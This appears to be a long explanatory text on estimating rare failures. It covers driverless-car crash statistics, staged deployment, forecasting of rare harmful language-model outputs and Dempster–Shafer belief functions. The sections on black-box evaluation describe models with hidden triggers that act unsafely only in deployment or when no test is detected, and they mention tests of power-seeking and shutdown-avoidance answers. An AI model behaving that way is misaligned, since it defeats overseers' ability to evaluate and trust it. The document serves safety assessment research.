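Human drivers do not report every crash to the police, but driverless car companies must report even minor ones to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate using a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, though it accepts that the share may vary by city. Without this correction, the estimate for human drivers would be about 700 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and the reduction would still be 74%. Waymo makes no correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so any under-reporting of those makes its cars look worse than they are.

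Crash rates also have to be compared in the same unit. In 2022 America had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so its rate has to be compared with the 3.3. Comparing it with the 1.9 would make a car that matched human drivers look about 1.7 times as dangerous as they are.

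To account for under-reporting, Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and kept only those for which a reasonable person would have called the police. Two of the three researchers had to agree on each crash, and they discussed the cases where two did not. They kept about 22% of the crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that 64 of these involved driverless Waymos, over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Allowing only for chance variation in the 64 crashes, the reduction would be between about 60% and 76%.

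These judgements are subjective, but errors in them would cancel the result only if the researchers had dismissed about 140 driverless Waymo crashes that people would normally report. They also found 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure. The two comparisons are not fully independent because both use crash reports and mileage that Waymo supplied. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates this way.

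Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers* objected that 89 Waymo crashes, a total that includes supervised driving, are too few to compare with 24 million crashes by human drivers. Waymo has correctly answered this kind of criticism by pointing out that the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the smaller sample. 64 events are enough to estimate a rate to within about 25%, and adding a trillion human miles to the comparison would hardly change that.

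A better objection is that the average human driver may be distracted or in an old car. Infobae reports that some critics therefore see the comparison mainly as proof that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo replies that the comparison measures its effect on traffic as it is. It also cites a study with Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Emergency braking cannot explain such a large difference, because according to Waymo it prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are only a quarter of all crashes. Waymo's largest reduction is at intersections, where it had 15 injury crashes instead of 404.

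Empty trips probably don't explain why driverless cars injure fewer people. Airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82%.

In separate research, Waymo has examined whether its software avoids collisions as well as a sober, attentive driver would. It has not compared their crash rates, because no one records exactly how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Waymo's adjustment for location also does not account for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The record includes almost no driving in snow and too few freeway miles for a comparison.

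Crash rates also leave out some failures. Smart Cities Dive mentions Waymos that drove into flooded streets, passed stopped school buses and got in the way of emergency vehicles. Someone could die because an ambulance was delayed, even if there was no collision. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that summary dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down such cases. His criticism is a reason not to base the whole safety argument on the reduction in injuries, though it does not cast doubt on the reduction itself.

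### Pooling cities and software versions

San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the injury crashes expected from human drivers, because the human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles there and 1.95 in Phoenix. Without San Francisco, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be 73% instead of 82%.

The choice of benchmark seems to matter most in San Francisco. Waymo found 90% fewer injury crashes there, its best result for a single area, but the IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, a much smaller reduction than in Phoenix or Los Angeles. One likely reason for the gap is that the two studies measure different outcomes over different years. Another is that the IIHS used the human crash rate for the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most. That weighting is right in principle, since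 it matches the human benchmark to Waymo's operational profile, but the overall figure then depends on how accurately that profile has been estimated.

A large percentage reduction in crashes can be weak evidence in cities where a fleet has driven few miles. Waymo lists 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers in Atlanta, where it has driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet no safer than they are would have a 15% chance of having none.

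The 271 million miles also combine many software versions. Waymo defends this by noting that researchers routinely group several manufacturers' systems when they study a technology such as emergency braking. Pooling versions gives a fair account of the service's past effect, but it is a poor way to detect problems with the current version. If a new release drove 16 million miles in a month and had serious crashes at the same rate as human drivers, it would have three or four, and the pooled data would still show about 90% fewer serious crashes than human drivers have.

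### Extending a safe record by stages

A regulator may not need proof of lifelong safety before letting a few more cars onto the road. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) develops the mathematics of staged deployment. As Salako and Muhammad summarise it, past safe operation supports a conservative lower bound on the chance of operating without a failure for a limited future period, the "confidence horizon". Early stages expose few people to risk, and each stage completed safely supports a longer horizon.

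A simplified calculation shows why this can work. Suppose that an assessor is 90% sure that the software has no fault that could cause a certain type of accident, and has no idea of the accident rate x if it does have one. After n miles without such an accident, the chance that the next m miles are also free of it is

(0.9 + 0.1e^(−x(n + m))) / (0.9 + 0.1e^(−xn))

If x is high, the first n miles would probably have exposed the fault. If x is very low, the next m miles will probably be safe anyway. The worst value is in between, and the assessor can calculate it for each horizon.

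| Next stage, compared with the safe record so far | Worst-case chance of no accident |
|---|---|
| One tenth as long | 99.6% |
| Equally long | 97.4% |
| Ten times as long | 92.7% |
| No record yet, unlimited driving | 90% |

An observer with no prior opinion would see only a 50% chance of another safe record of the same length, so most of the 97.4% comes from the initial 90% belief. That belief is plausible only for accidents that fault-free software would never cause, which excludes being hit from behind.

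Risk also accumulates over small increases in mileage. Growing from one million safe miles to 100 million takes 49 stages if each adds a tenth to the miles already driven. The worst-case risk in each stage is below 0.4%, but the risk over the whole sequence could come close to 10%, the assessor's original doubt about the software. A regulator who approves one stage at a time should therefore also consider the total risk.

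### When the car or its surroundings change

The calculation assumes that the next stage resembles the last, but companies update their software and move into new cities. Salako and Muhammad warn that their results hold only between significant changes of either kind. To use evidence from before a change, an assessor also has to assume improvement, for example with 90% confidence that the car is no more likely to fail after the change than before it.

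*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through an example in which a car moves to a new operating environment. The assessor starts with 80% confidence in a strict target and 90% confidence that the new environment is no worse, because adverse scenarios make up 9% of driving there, compared with 14% in the old one. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new environment, worst-case confidence that the car meets the requirement is 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old environment raises it to 0.899, where it levels off because more old evidence cannot remove the doubt about whether the new environment is no worse. Further scenarios from the new environment increase confidence more.

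*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation before the change* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) derived results for a changed vehicle under assumptions of this kind. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and Strigini (2024) added prior confidence that the software has no faults, and showed that the old version's record can help while the new version has driven little.

An assessor can use the worst-case formula for failure-free driving to estimate how much new driving is needed. Suppose the old record and the analysis of an update together make the assessor 95% sure that the new version's rate of serious crashes is at most a fifth of the human rate. The assessor then needs about 10 million miles without a serious crash to be 99% sure that the new version is no worse than human drivers. Waymo's whole fleet would cover that distance in two or three weeks. The same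 calculation for deaths requires 189 million miles without a death, or almost a year of driving with no further update. It also starts from an equivalent belief about the death rate, which Waymo's record does not yet support.

The assumption that an update improves safety is most useful when the old version has a long clean record, but that is also when it is hardest to justify. Such a record suggests that the old version was very safe, so the new one could be much worse but only slightly better. An engineer who is 95% sure that updates usually help should be less sure about an update to an excellent version. The old road record cannot show whether the new version is safer, so the evidence has to come from testing the new version and analysing what changed. That analysis is difficult for a retrained neural network.

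Waymo approves new software by assessing each release against its own acceptance criteria and safety case, not by using the road total. It treats the later crash record as a check on that process. The record is therefore statistical evidence of how well Waymo approves releases, like the aviation record that Littlewood and Strigini examined. To apply it to the next release, an assessor would need to know how many earlier releases met their safety targets, which the pooled mileage does not show.

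## Estimating rare failures of language models

A developer can test a language model on thousands of queries before release, but users will soon send it many more. Suppose that a model gives dangerous instructions once in ten million queries. If the developer tests 10,000 queries, the chance of seeing the failure at least once is 0.1%. Over a billion queries in use, it should happen about 100 times. At 95% confidence, 10,000 tests without a failure show only that the failure probability is below 0.0003, which would allow up to 300,000 failures in a billion queries. Showing that it is below one in ten million would take about 30 million tests without a failure, and someone would have to judge every answer.

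Language models also add a second source of chance. A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same query can get a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. If P(x) is the probability that a user sends query x, and e(x) is the probability that a random answer to x is harmful, the failure probability per query is

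the sum, over all possible queries, of P(x) × e(x)

P(x) is the operational profile. An estimate can be wrong because the testers used the wrong queries or because they saw too few answers to each one.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A test that records only success or failure loses information. If 100 attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous instructions all fail, some may still have been much more likely to succeed than others. One might succeed once in 1,000 repetitions and another once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the elicitation probability, e(x), of every query in a test set, which is the probability that the query produces the behavior being tested for. They then work out how the highest values grow with the number of queries. Most of these researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the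 Claude models.

Their method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the largest values follow one of three standard patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. They first turn each elicitation probability e into a score

s = −ln(−ln e)

which rises as e rises. Under the Gumbel pattern, the score that only one query in n exceeds lies on a straight line when plotted against ln n. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to the number of queries expected in use. Their reason for choosing this pattern is an analogy with how a model's error falls during training, so the real support for it has to come from how well the forecasts work.

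In a simplified example with two points instead of ten, one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of queries grows tenfold. A straight-line fit assumes that it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase. The forecast is therefore that one query in 10,000 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 has at least 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%. If the measured 10⁻⁴ was too high by a factor of three, the 1.7% forecast is too high by a factor of five.

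The fitted line provides forecasts of three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as one half. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of n queries once:

1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ)

Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query looks dangerous. If each of 500,000 queries independently has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a failure, the probability of at least one failure is 99.3%.

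### How accurate the forecasts were

For each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, Jones and colleagues had a model generate 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to make forecasts, then checked the forecasts against the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability that a model would write one particular sentence containing the dangerous information. They also generated 100,000 system prompts, instructions that give a model a role such as sales assistant. They used these prompts to forecast how likely a model was to choose the undesirable answer to multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

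The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The simpler method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the highest ones.

| Forecast | Error of the Gumbel method | Error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, one dangerous sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, one dangerous keyword | 0.8 | 3.7 |
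| Aggregate risk, one dangerous sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, undesirable multiple-choice answer | 0.06 | 0.12 |

For the dangerous sentence, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The figure was 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by more than a factor of 1,000 on average.

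The Gumbel method tends to err by overestimating the risk. Its forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A forecaster who knew the exact elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, and used it as the forecast, would be too low 63% of the time, because the highest of n queries has a 63% chance of exceeding that value.

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test closer to the real concern. They took 100 to 500 random answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted an answer as dangerous if it contained the key information in any wording. The average error for the worst query fell to 0.17. This is encouraging, though some of the improvement may come from the higher probabilities involved, which leave less room for a forecast to be wrong by a large factor. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst query would produce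 a dangerous answer more than half the time.

The method assumes that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries. That assumption fails when attackers adapt to the model's refusals or users find new uses for the model. The forecast also relies on only ten scores, which vary between test sets. A small test set may not reach the part of the distribution where the straight line begins. If one query in a million is in a language that the safety training hardly covered, the ten highest scores out of 1,000 will almost certainly not include one from such a query.

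The experiments extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion requires a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the forecasts to extend smoothly to that scale, but they could not check this, which would take millions to billions of queries. The same difficulty undermined the attempt to extrapolate a line fitted to six software bugs to the failure rates required in aviation.

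### Rare answers to the same question

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) hold the question fixed in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, so only the answers vary randomly. They put 313 harmful questions, without trick wording, to five models trained to refuse such requests. They first recorded the answer each model gave when it always picked the most probable token. They then randomly sampled 10,000 answers to every question and had another model judge which were harmful.

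| Model | Questions with a harmful first answer | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, 63% of questions would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, at least for its answers. Angell and colleagues accept that automated judges make mistakes, but measuring probabilities this small requires a judge that makes almost none.

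Sampling 10,000 answers to every question also takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling, the technique engineers use to simulate rare crashes. They alter the model's internal activity so that it refuses less often, sample answers from this unsafe version, and weight each answer by how probable it is under the original model. With 500 samples, they can estimate the probability of an unsafe answer even when it is around one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of containing one.

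They compared these estimates with 10,000 ordinary samples, leaving out questions for which those samples included no harmful answer. The comparison therefore cannot confirm estimates far below one in 10,000, such as the 5 × 10⁻¹² they report for one question to Phi-4. The method also needs access to the model's internals, and they tested it only on single questions to models that do not write out their reasoning before answering.

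A precise estimate of how often a model gives a harmful answer to one question may be a poor predictor of how often it does so when the question is reworded. Angell and colleagues had the model Grok-3 write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 questions. When they asked Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million. When they asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread", the probability was 19%, about 200,000 times as high.

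The rewordings gave them 7,725 queries, which they split at random into an evaluation set (30%) and a deployment set (70%). They used the evaluation set to forecast how likely the worst of n unseen queries is to exceed a given harm probability τ. If F(τ) is the share of queries at or below τ, the chance is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if 1% of queries exceed τ, the chance that at least one of 100 unseen queries exceeds it is 63%. Angell and colleagues report that the forecasts reliably matched the results on the deployment set at different thresholds.

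That is a much easier test than the one Jones and colleagues set themselves, because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set. A random split also puts seven or eight rewordings of a typical question in the evaluation set and the rest in the deployment set, so hardly any question was new. The result supports forecasts for new wordings of familiar questions, but it is much weaker evidence about kinds of questions the developers never thought to include.

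### Rare prompts

RARETRAP, a method from September 2026, instead treats the choice of prompt as the source of randomness. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) set ten open-weight models (whose internal values anyone can download) to always pick the most probable token, so that each prompt has only one answer. They looked for two kinds of answer that waste computing, rather than for harmful content: answers of at least 20,000 tokens and answers that repeat themselves almost completely.

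The program draws 200 random numbers and uses a fixed formula to turn them into 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a small language model, called the surrogate. The formula does not ensure that the tokens form a sentence. Anyone can reproduce the prompt distribution exactly, and the method needs no access to the internals of the model under test.

The program then approaches the rare behaviour in stages, like the splitting methods for traffic violations. For Qwen3-14B, with prompts based on the surrogate Qwen3-0.6B, the longest tenth of the first 1,000 answers had at least 330 tokens. The program varied the prompts behind those answers and kept only changes that left the answer at 330 tokens or more. The longest tenth of this second group had at least 562 tokens. In the third group, 39.4% of the answers reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of an answer that long is 0.1 × 0.1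 × 0.394, or about 0.004.

This took 2,800 queries. Ordinary sampling with the same number would have found about 11 such answers, so the gain here is modest, but it is larger for rarer behaviour. Eshra and colleagues also tested two commercial models. They estimated the probability of an answer of at least 20,000 tokens at 0.013 for GPT-5.4 and 0.0003 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its higher reasoning setting. The Claude estimate took 3,700 queries, in which ordinary sampling would have found about one such answer. Both models chose their tokens at random, so these two estimates also include chance in the answers.

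The estimates depend heavily on the surrogate. The next table gives the estimated probability of an answer of at least 20,000 tokens for prompts from the tested model's own vocabulary and for prompts from Qwen3-0.6B.

| Model tested | Prompts from its own vocabulary | Prompts from Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 0.545 | 0.009 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.305 | 0.018 |
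| Mistral-7B | 0.019 | 0.090 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.003 | 0.004 |

Changing the surrogate changes the estimate for Nemotron by a factor of almost 60 and moves the estimate for Mistral in the opposite direction. The formula also matters. When Eshra and colleagues kept Nemotron's own vocabulary but replaced their formula with a plainer random one, the model's median answer length fell from the limit of 20,003 tokens to 592.

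Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their figures as controlled reference measures, not as rates to expect in use. Comparing models on the same prompts is a sensible use of the figures, but even then they can reflect several factors at once. A safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts before Claude could answer them, so Claude's low figure partly measures the filter. In four cases with open-weight models, the average estimate agreed with ordinary sampling, and Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those cases cover.

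A developer would want to measure rare behaviour on realistic prompts. Eshra and colleagues point to OpenAI's deployment simulation, which tests a model on conversations resembling real use but cannot measure very rare behaviour. RARETRAP can measure rarer behaviour, but on prompts that few users would write.

### Limits of testing from the outside

All these methods need some sign of the failure in the test data. If a context makes up a fraction ε of the test distribution, the formula for a failure-free record also gives the probability that the context never appears in m independent tests:

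(1 − ε)ᵐ

With ε at one in 10,000 and 1,000 tests, this is 90%.

Srivastava (2026) builds on this in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a February preprint, to ask how wrong an outside tester's estimate must be if the tester sees only inputs and outputs. Srivastava compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except in certain trigger contexts. Trigger contexts make up at most a fraction ε of the test inputs but at least a fraction δ of the inputs the model receives in use. L is the difference in average harm between trigger contexts and all others, on a scale from zero to one.

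For a passive tester, who draws m independent inputs from the test distribution, the average error for at least one of the two models is at least

(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

Suppose ε is one in 10,000, δ is 10%, L is 1 and the tester runs 1,000 tests. The bound is then 0.023, although the true risks of the two models differ by only 0.1.

As long as no trigger appears, both models produce the same results, so the tester has to give the same estimate for both. The true risks are at least δL apart, so any single estimate is wrong by at least δL/2 on average over the two models. This simple argument gives a bound twice as high as Srivastava's.

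An adaptive tester chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers, as people do when they try to break a model. For this case, Srivastava scatters the triggers at random over all possible inputs, so that every new query hits one with probability ε however cleverly the tester chooses. The average error in the worst case is then at least

(εL / 4) × (1 − mε)

With the same numbers, this bound is about 0.00002, a thousandth of the passive bound. Randomly scattered triggers are as rare in use as in testing, so the tester can miss only a small risk. The bound reaches zero once m equals 1/ε.

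Srivastava needs a cryptographic assumption to make the triggers rare for an adaptive tester but common in use. The model reacts to inputs that pass a secret check, and only its deployers hold the key for producing such inputs. No tester with realistic computing power could then tell the unsafe model from a safe one. The result no longer holds if the tester can run the secret check separately, because constructing a trigger is then easy.

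All three results also assume that nothing the unsafe model does outside the trigger contexts reveals its unsafe behaviour. Srivastava states that the results concern worst cases and do not imply that typical models behave this way. They rule out a guarantee from black-box tests alone, but a developer who knows something about how a model was built may have good reason to think the worst case unlikely.

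The passive bound is easy to verify, but other parts of the preprint are less reliable. Srivastava argues that testers who can inspect a model's internals avoid these limits if they have a probe that detects triggers better than chance. However, the formula that corrects for the probe's mistakes can give the wrong answer. If 10% of inputs are triggers, the probe is right 90% of the time, and the model does harm on all trigger inputs and no others, the formula estimates the rate of harm on trigger inputs as 0.56 instead of 1. The preprint's sample size for this method is therefore unsupported, although inspecting a model's internals may still help.

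### When a model behaves differently in tests

The passive bound falls as m grows because the tests eventually include trigger contexts. If the trigger is the absence of any sign of a test, the tests never include one. Then ε is zero, so (1 − ε)ᵐ equals one and the error stays at δL/4 or more, however many tests are run.

A model can behave differently in tests and in real use without any intention to deceive. Test questions may be shorter, tidier or more openly dangerous than real ones, and training may have shaped the model's responses to such questions. Jones and colleagues warn, for example, that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behavior on open-ended prompts. Srivastava mentions emerging evidence that models can distinguish tests from real use, but does not measure how often this happens.

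Like doubt about a test harness, this possibility limits how confident an assessor can become, however many tests the model passes. To exceed that limit, the assessor needs evidence from settings the model cannot distinguish from ordinary use, such as records of real conversations after release.

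## Belief functions: representing what the evidence leaves open

An assessor may have to state the probability that a language model behaves the same way in tests and in ordinary use, even with no evidence either way. The natural choice is then 0.5. Another assessor might also settle on 0.5 after studying the model for years and finding strong evidence on both sides. A safety argument that records only the number does not show whether the evidence is balanced or missing.

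Belief functions distinguish the two cases by letting an assessor leave some support uncommitted. Arthur Dempster developed the mathematics at Harvard in the 1960s. In *Statistical Inference from a Dempster-Shafer Perspective* (2010), he recalls wanting to extend a method of R. A. Fisher's that produced probabilities for an unknown quantity without a prior but could not handle data made up of successes and failures. His solution, in *New Methods for Reasoning Towards Posterior Distributions Based on Sample Data* (1966), gave a lower and an upper probability instead of a single one. *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (Shafer, 2016) describes how Shafer turned this into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book. Safety engineers have since applied Dempster–Shafer theory to arguments drawn in GSN, for example in *D-S Theory for Argument Confidence Assessment* (Wang, Guiochet and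 colleagues, 2016) and *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure* (Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet, 2024).

### Belief mass, belief and plausibility

For a single claim, the assessor divides a total of one among three options: the claim is true, the claim is false, or it could be either. Each share is called a belief mass, written m.

m(true) + m(false) + m(either) = 1

The mass on "either" is the uncommitted mass. Belief in the claim is the support that implies it, and plausibility is the support that does not contradict it:

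belief = m(true)

plausibility = m(true) + m(either) = 1 − m(false)

The uncommitted mass is the gap between the two.

| Evidence | m(true) | m(false) | m(either) | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Strong and evenly balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One source in favour | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

Suppes and Zanotti call the case in the first row maximum ignorance in *On Using Random Relations to Generate Upper and Lower Probabilities*. Ordinary probability has no equivalent of the third row, because a probability of 0.8 for a claim always means 0.2 against it.

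Shafer explains such numbers by comparing evidence to a witness, an idea he found in a 1699 article by the clergyman George Hooper. A witness who is reliable with probability 0.8 says a claim is true. The claim is true if the witness is reliable, and may still be true if the witness is unreliable and the testimony is worthless. The claim therefore has a degree of belief of 0.8, its denial has 0, and the remaining 0.2 is uncommitted.

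With more than two possibilities, an assessor can give mass to any group of them. *The Dempster–Shafer calculus for statisticians* (Dempster, 2007) gives the example of an unreliable counter that has recorded five rare events. The assessor gives 0.5 to "exactly five", 0.25 to "four or five" and 0.25 to "five or six". Belief in a statement is the total mass of the groups that imply it, and plausibility is the total mass of the groups compatible with it. "At most five" has a belief of 0.75 and a plausibility of 1, while "exactly four" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.25.

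### Dempster's rule

Suppose one source supports a claim with mass 0.8 and a second, independent source supports it with mass 0.7. Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from the first source by each mass from the second and assigns each product to the possibilities consistent with both.

| | Second source: true (0.7) | Second source: either (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| **First source: true (0.8)** | true: 0.56 | true: 0.24 |
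| **First source: either (0.2)** | true: 0.14 | either: 0.06 |

The three products for "true" add up to 0.94, which leaves 0.06 uncommitted. In Hooper's terms, the claim remains open only if both witnesses are unreliable, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

If the second source instead supports the denial with 0.5, one of the products is a contradiction.

| | Second source: false (0.5) | Second source: either (0.5) |
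|---|---|---|
| **First source: true (0.8)** | contradiction: 0.40 | true: 0.40 |
| **First source: either (0.2)** | false: 0.10 | either: 0.10 |

The two witnesses cannot both be reliable, so the rule removes the 0.40 and divides the other products by the 0.60 that is left. The claim gets 0.67, the denial 0.17, and 0.17 stays uncommitted. In general, the combined mass of any possibility or group of possibilities A is

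m(A) = (sum of all products that go to A) / (1 − K)

where K is the total of the contradictory products, which Dempster calls the conflict. The order in which an assessor combines the sources makes no difference. If K = 1, there is nothing left to divide and the rule gives no answer.

Dempster considers conflict neither good nor bad in itself, since it may just rule out impossible combinations or may show that one of the sources is wrong. An assessor should therefore report K along with the result. If one source supports a claim with 0.99 and another supports its denial with 0.99, the rule discards 98% of the mass, gives about 0.497 to each side and leaves only 0.005 uncommitted. Without K, this result would look like balanced evidence on a well-studied question.

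### Counting the same evidence twice

A development team's report on a test set supports a safety claim with a belief of 0.8. A consultant then analyses the same test set and also arrives at 0.8. If an assessor treats the two reports as independent, Dempster's rule gives 1 − 0.2², or 0.96. Ten such reports would give about 0.9999999. The correct belief is still 0.8, because all the reports rest on the same tests. Engineers made the same mistake about redundant programs when they assumed that separate teams would make independent errors.

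Shafer's 1976 book restricted the rule to "entirely distinct" bodies of evidence. Under Dempster's 2010 test, sources are independent if accepting the assessment from one does not change the assessments from the others. The two reports fail this test, because anyone who accepted from one report that the test set was sound would also trust the other report more.

These definitions leave a lot to judgement. In a foreword to *Classic Works of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions* (Yager and Liu, 2007), Dempster and Shafer acknowledge that people were still asking, as they had in the 1980s, how to tell whether bodies of evidence are independent and what to do if they are not.

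### Discounting an unreliable source

An assessor who doubts a source can discount it before combining it with others. If the source is reliable with probability α, the assessor multiplies its masses for the claim and the denial by α and moves the rest to the uncommitted mass. For example, if a test supports a claim with 0.8 and the laboratory is reliable with probability 0.9, the discounted support is 0.72 and the uncommitted mass is 0.28. Hooper used the same rule for hearsay, where one witness reports what another said and the listener multiplies their reliabilities.

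Discounting also reduces conflict. If the source that supported the denial with 0.5 has a 50% chance of being reliable, its support falls to 0.25. Combining this with the 0.8 support for the claim now gives 0.75 for the claim, 0.06 for the denial and 0.19 uncommitted.

When the same doubt applies to several sources, the assessor has to combine the sources first and then discount the result. Suppose two separate tests run in the same simulator. Each would support the claim with belief 0.9 if the simulator represented real roads, and the probability that it does is also 0.9. Discounting each test first gives two beliefs of 0.81, which combine to 0.96. That is too high, because both tests are worthless if the simulator is wrong. Combining the tests first gives 0.99, and discounting that once gives 0.89. However many tests the team adds in this simulator, the belief cannot rise above 0.9, just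 as doubt about a test harness limited confidence in the Bayesian examples.

Shafer similarly argues that an assessor's list of possibilities must be detailed enough to separate the uncertainties in different bodies of evidence. Here, the list has to include whether the simulator is representative. Someone still has to judge the value of α, as with the prior confidence θ in conservative Bayesian inference.

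### From test counts to belief

Dempster's 1966 paper shows how to derive the masses from repeated trials instead of judgement. He represented each trial by a random number between 0 and 1, which we can think of as the trial's difficulty. The system succeeds whenever the difficulty is at most p, its unknown probability of success.

After n trials with r successes, the r easiest trials must be the successes. So p lies somewhere between the difficulty of the hardest success and that of the easiest failure. The n difficulties split the range from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps, and the difficulty of the next trial is equally likely to fall into any of them. If it falls into one of the r gaps below the hardest success, the system will succeed. If it falls into one of the n − r gaps above the easiest failure, the system will fail. The remaining gap contains p itself, so the result could go either way.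 The masses for the next trial are therefore

success: r/(n + 1)

failure: (n − r)/(n + 1)

uncommitted: 1/(n + 1)

After r successes in n trials, Dempster's lower probability that the next trial succeeds is r/(n + 1), and his upper probability is (r + 1)/(n + 1). Denœux (2006), in *Constructing Belief Functions from Sample Data Using Multinomial Confidence Regions*, expresses the same result as three masses. A Bayesian who starts by treating all values of p, the probability of success, as equally likely gets (r + 1)/(n + 2), which always lies between Dempster's two bounds.

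| Record | Lower probability of success | Upper probability of success | Uniform Bayesian prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trials | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 successes in 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.667 |
| 10 successes in 10 | 0.909 | 1 | 0.917 |
| 300 successes in 300 | 0.9967 | 1 | 0.9967 |

For the next trial, the two approaches soon give almost the same answer. They differ much more on a claim about the failure probability itself. Dempster's formulas give these results for a pedestrian detector after 300 encounters:

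| Misses | Claim about the miss probability | Belief in the claim | Belief in its denial | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1 in 100 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0 | Below 1 in 1,000 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 1 | Below 1 in 100 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 1 | Below 1 in 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.74 | 0.22 |

The 0.95 in the first row is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, the confidence level of the zero-failure bound. In the second row, a Bayesian with a uniform prior would be 74% sure that the detector misses more than one pedestrian in 1,000, although it has not missed anyone. That 74% comes from the prior, which put nearly all its probability on higher miss rates. Dempster's method leaves the same 74% uncommitted, which better describes what 300 encounters without a miss show. Once the detector misses someone, the test provides evidence against the stricter claim, and most of the mass moves to that claim's denial.

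Denœux mentions the criticism that the hidden random numbers are artificial, but Philippe Smets reached the same masses without them. He started from the principle that belief in an event should equal its long-run frequency once that frequency is known. With more than two possible outcomes, the calculations quickly become too hard to do with formulas.

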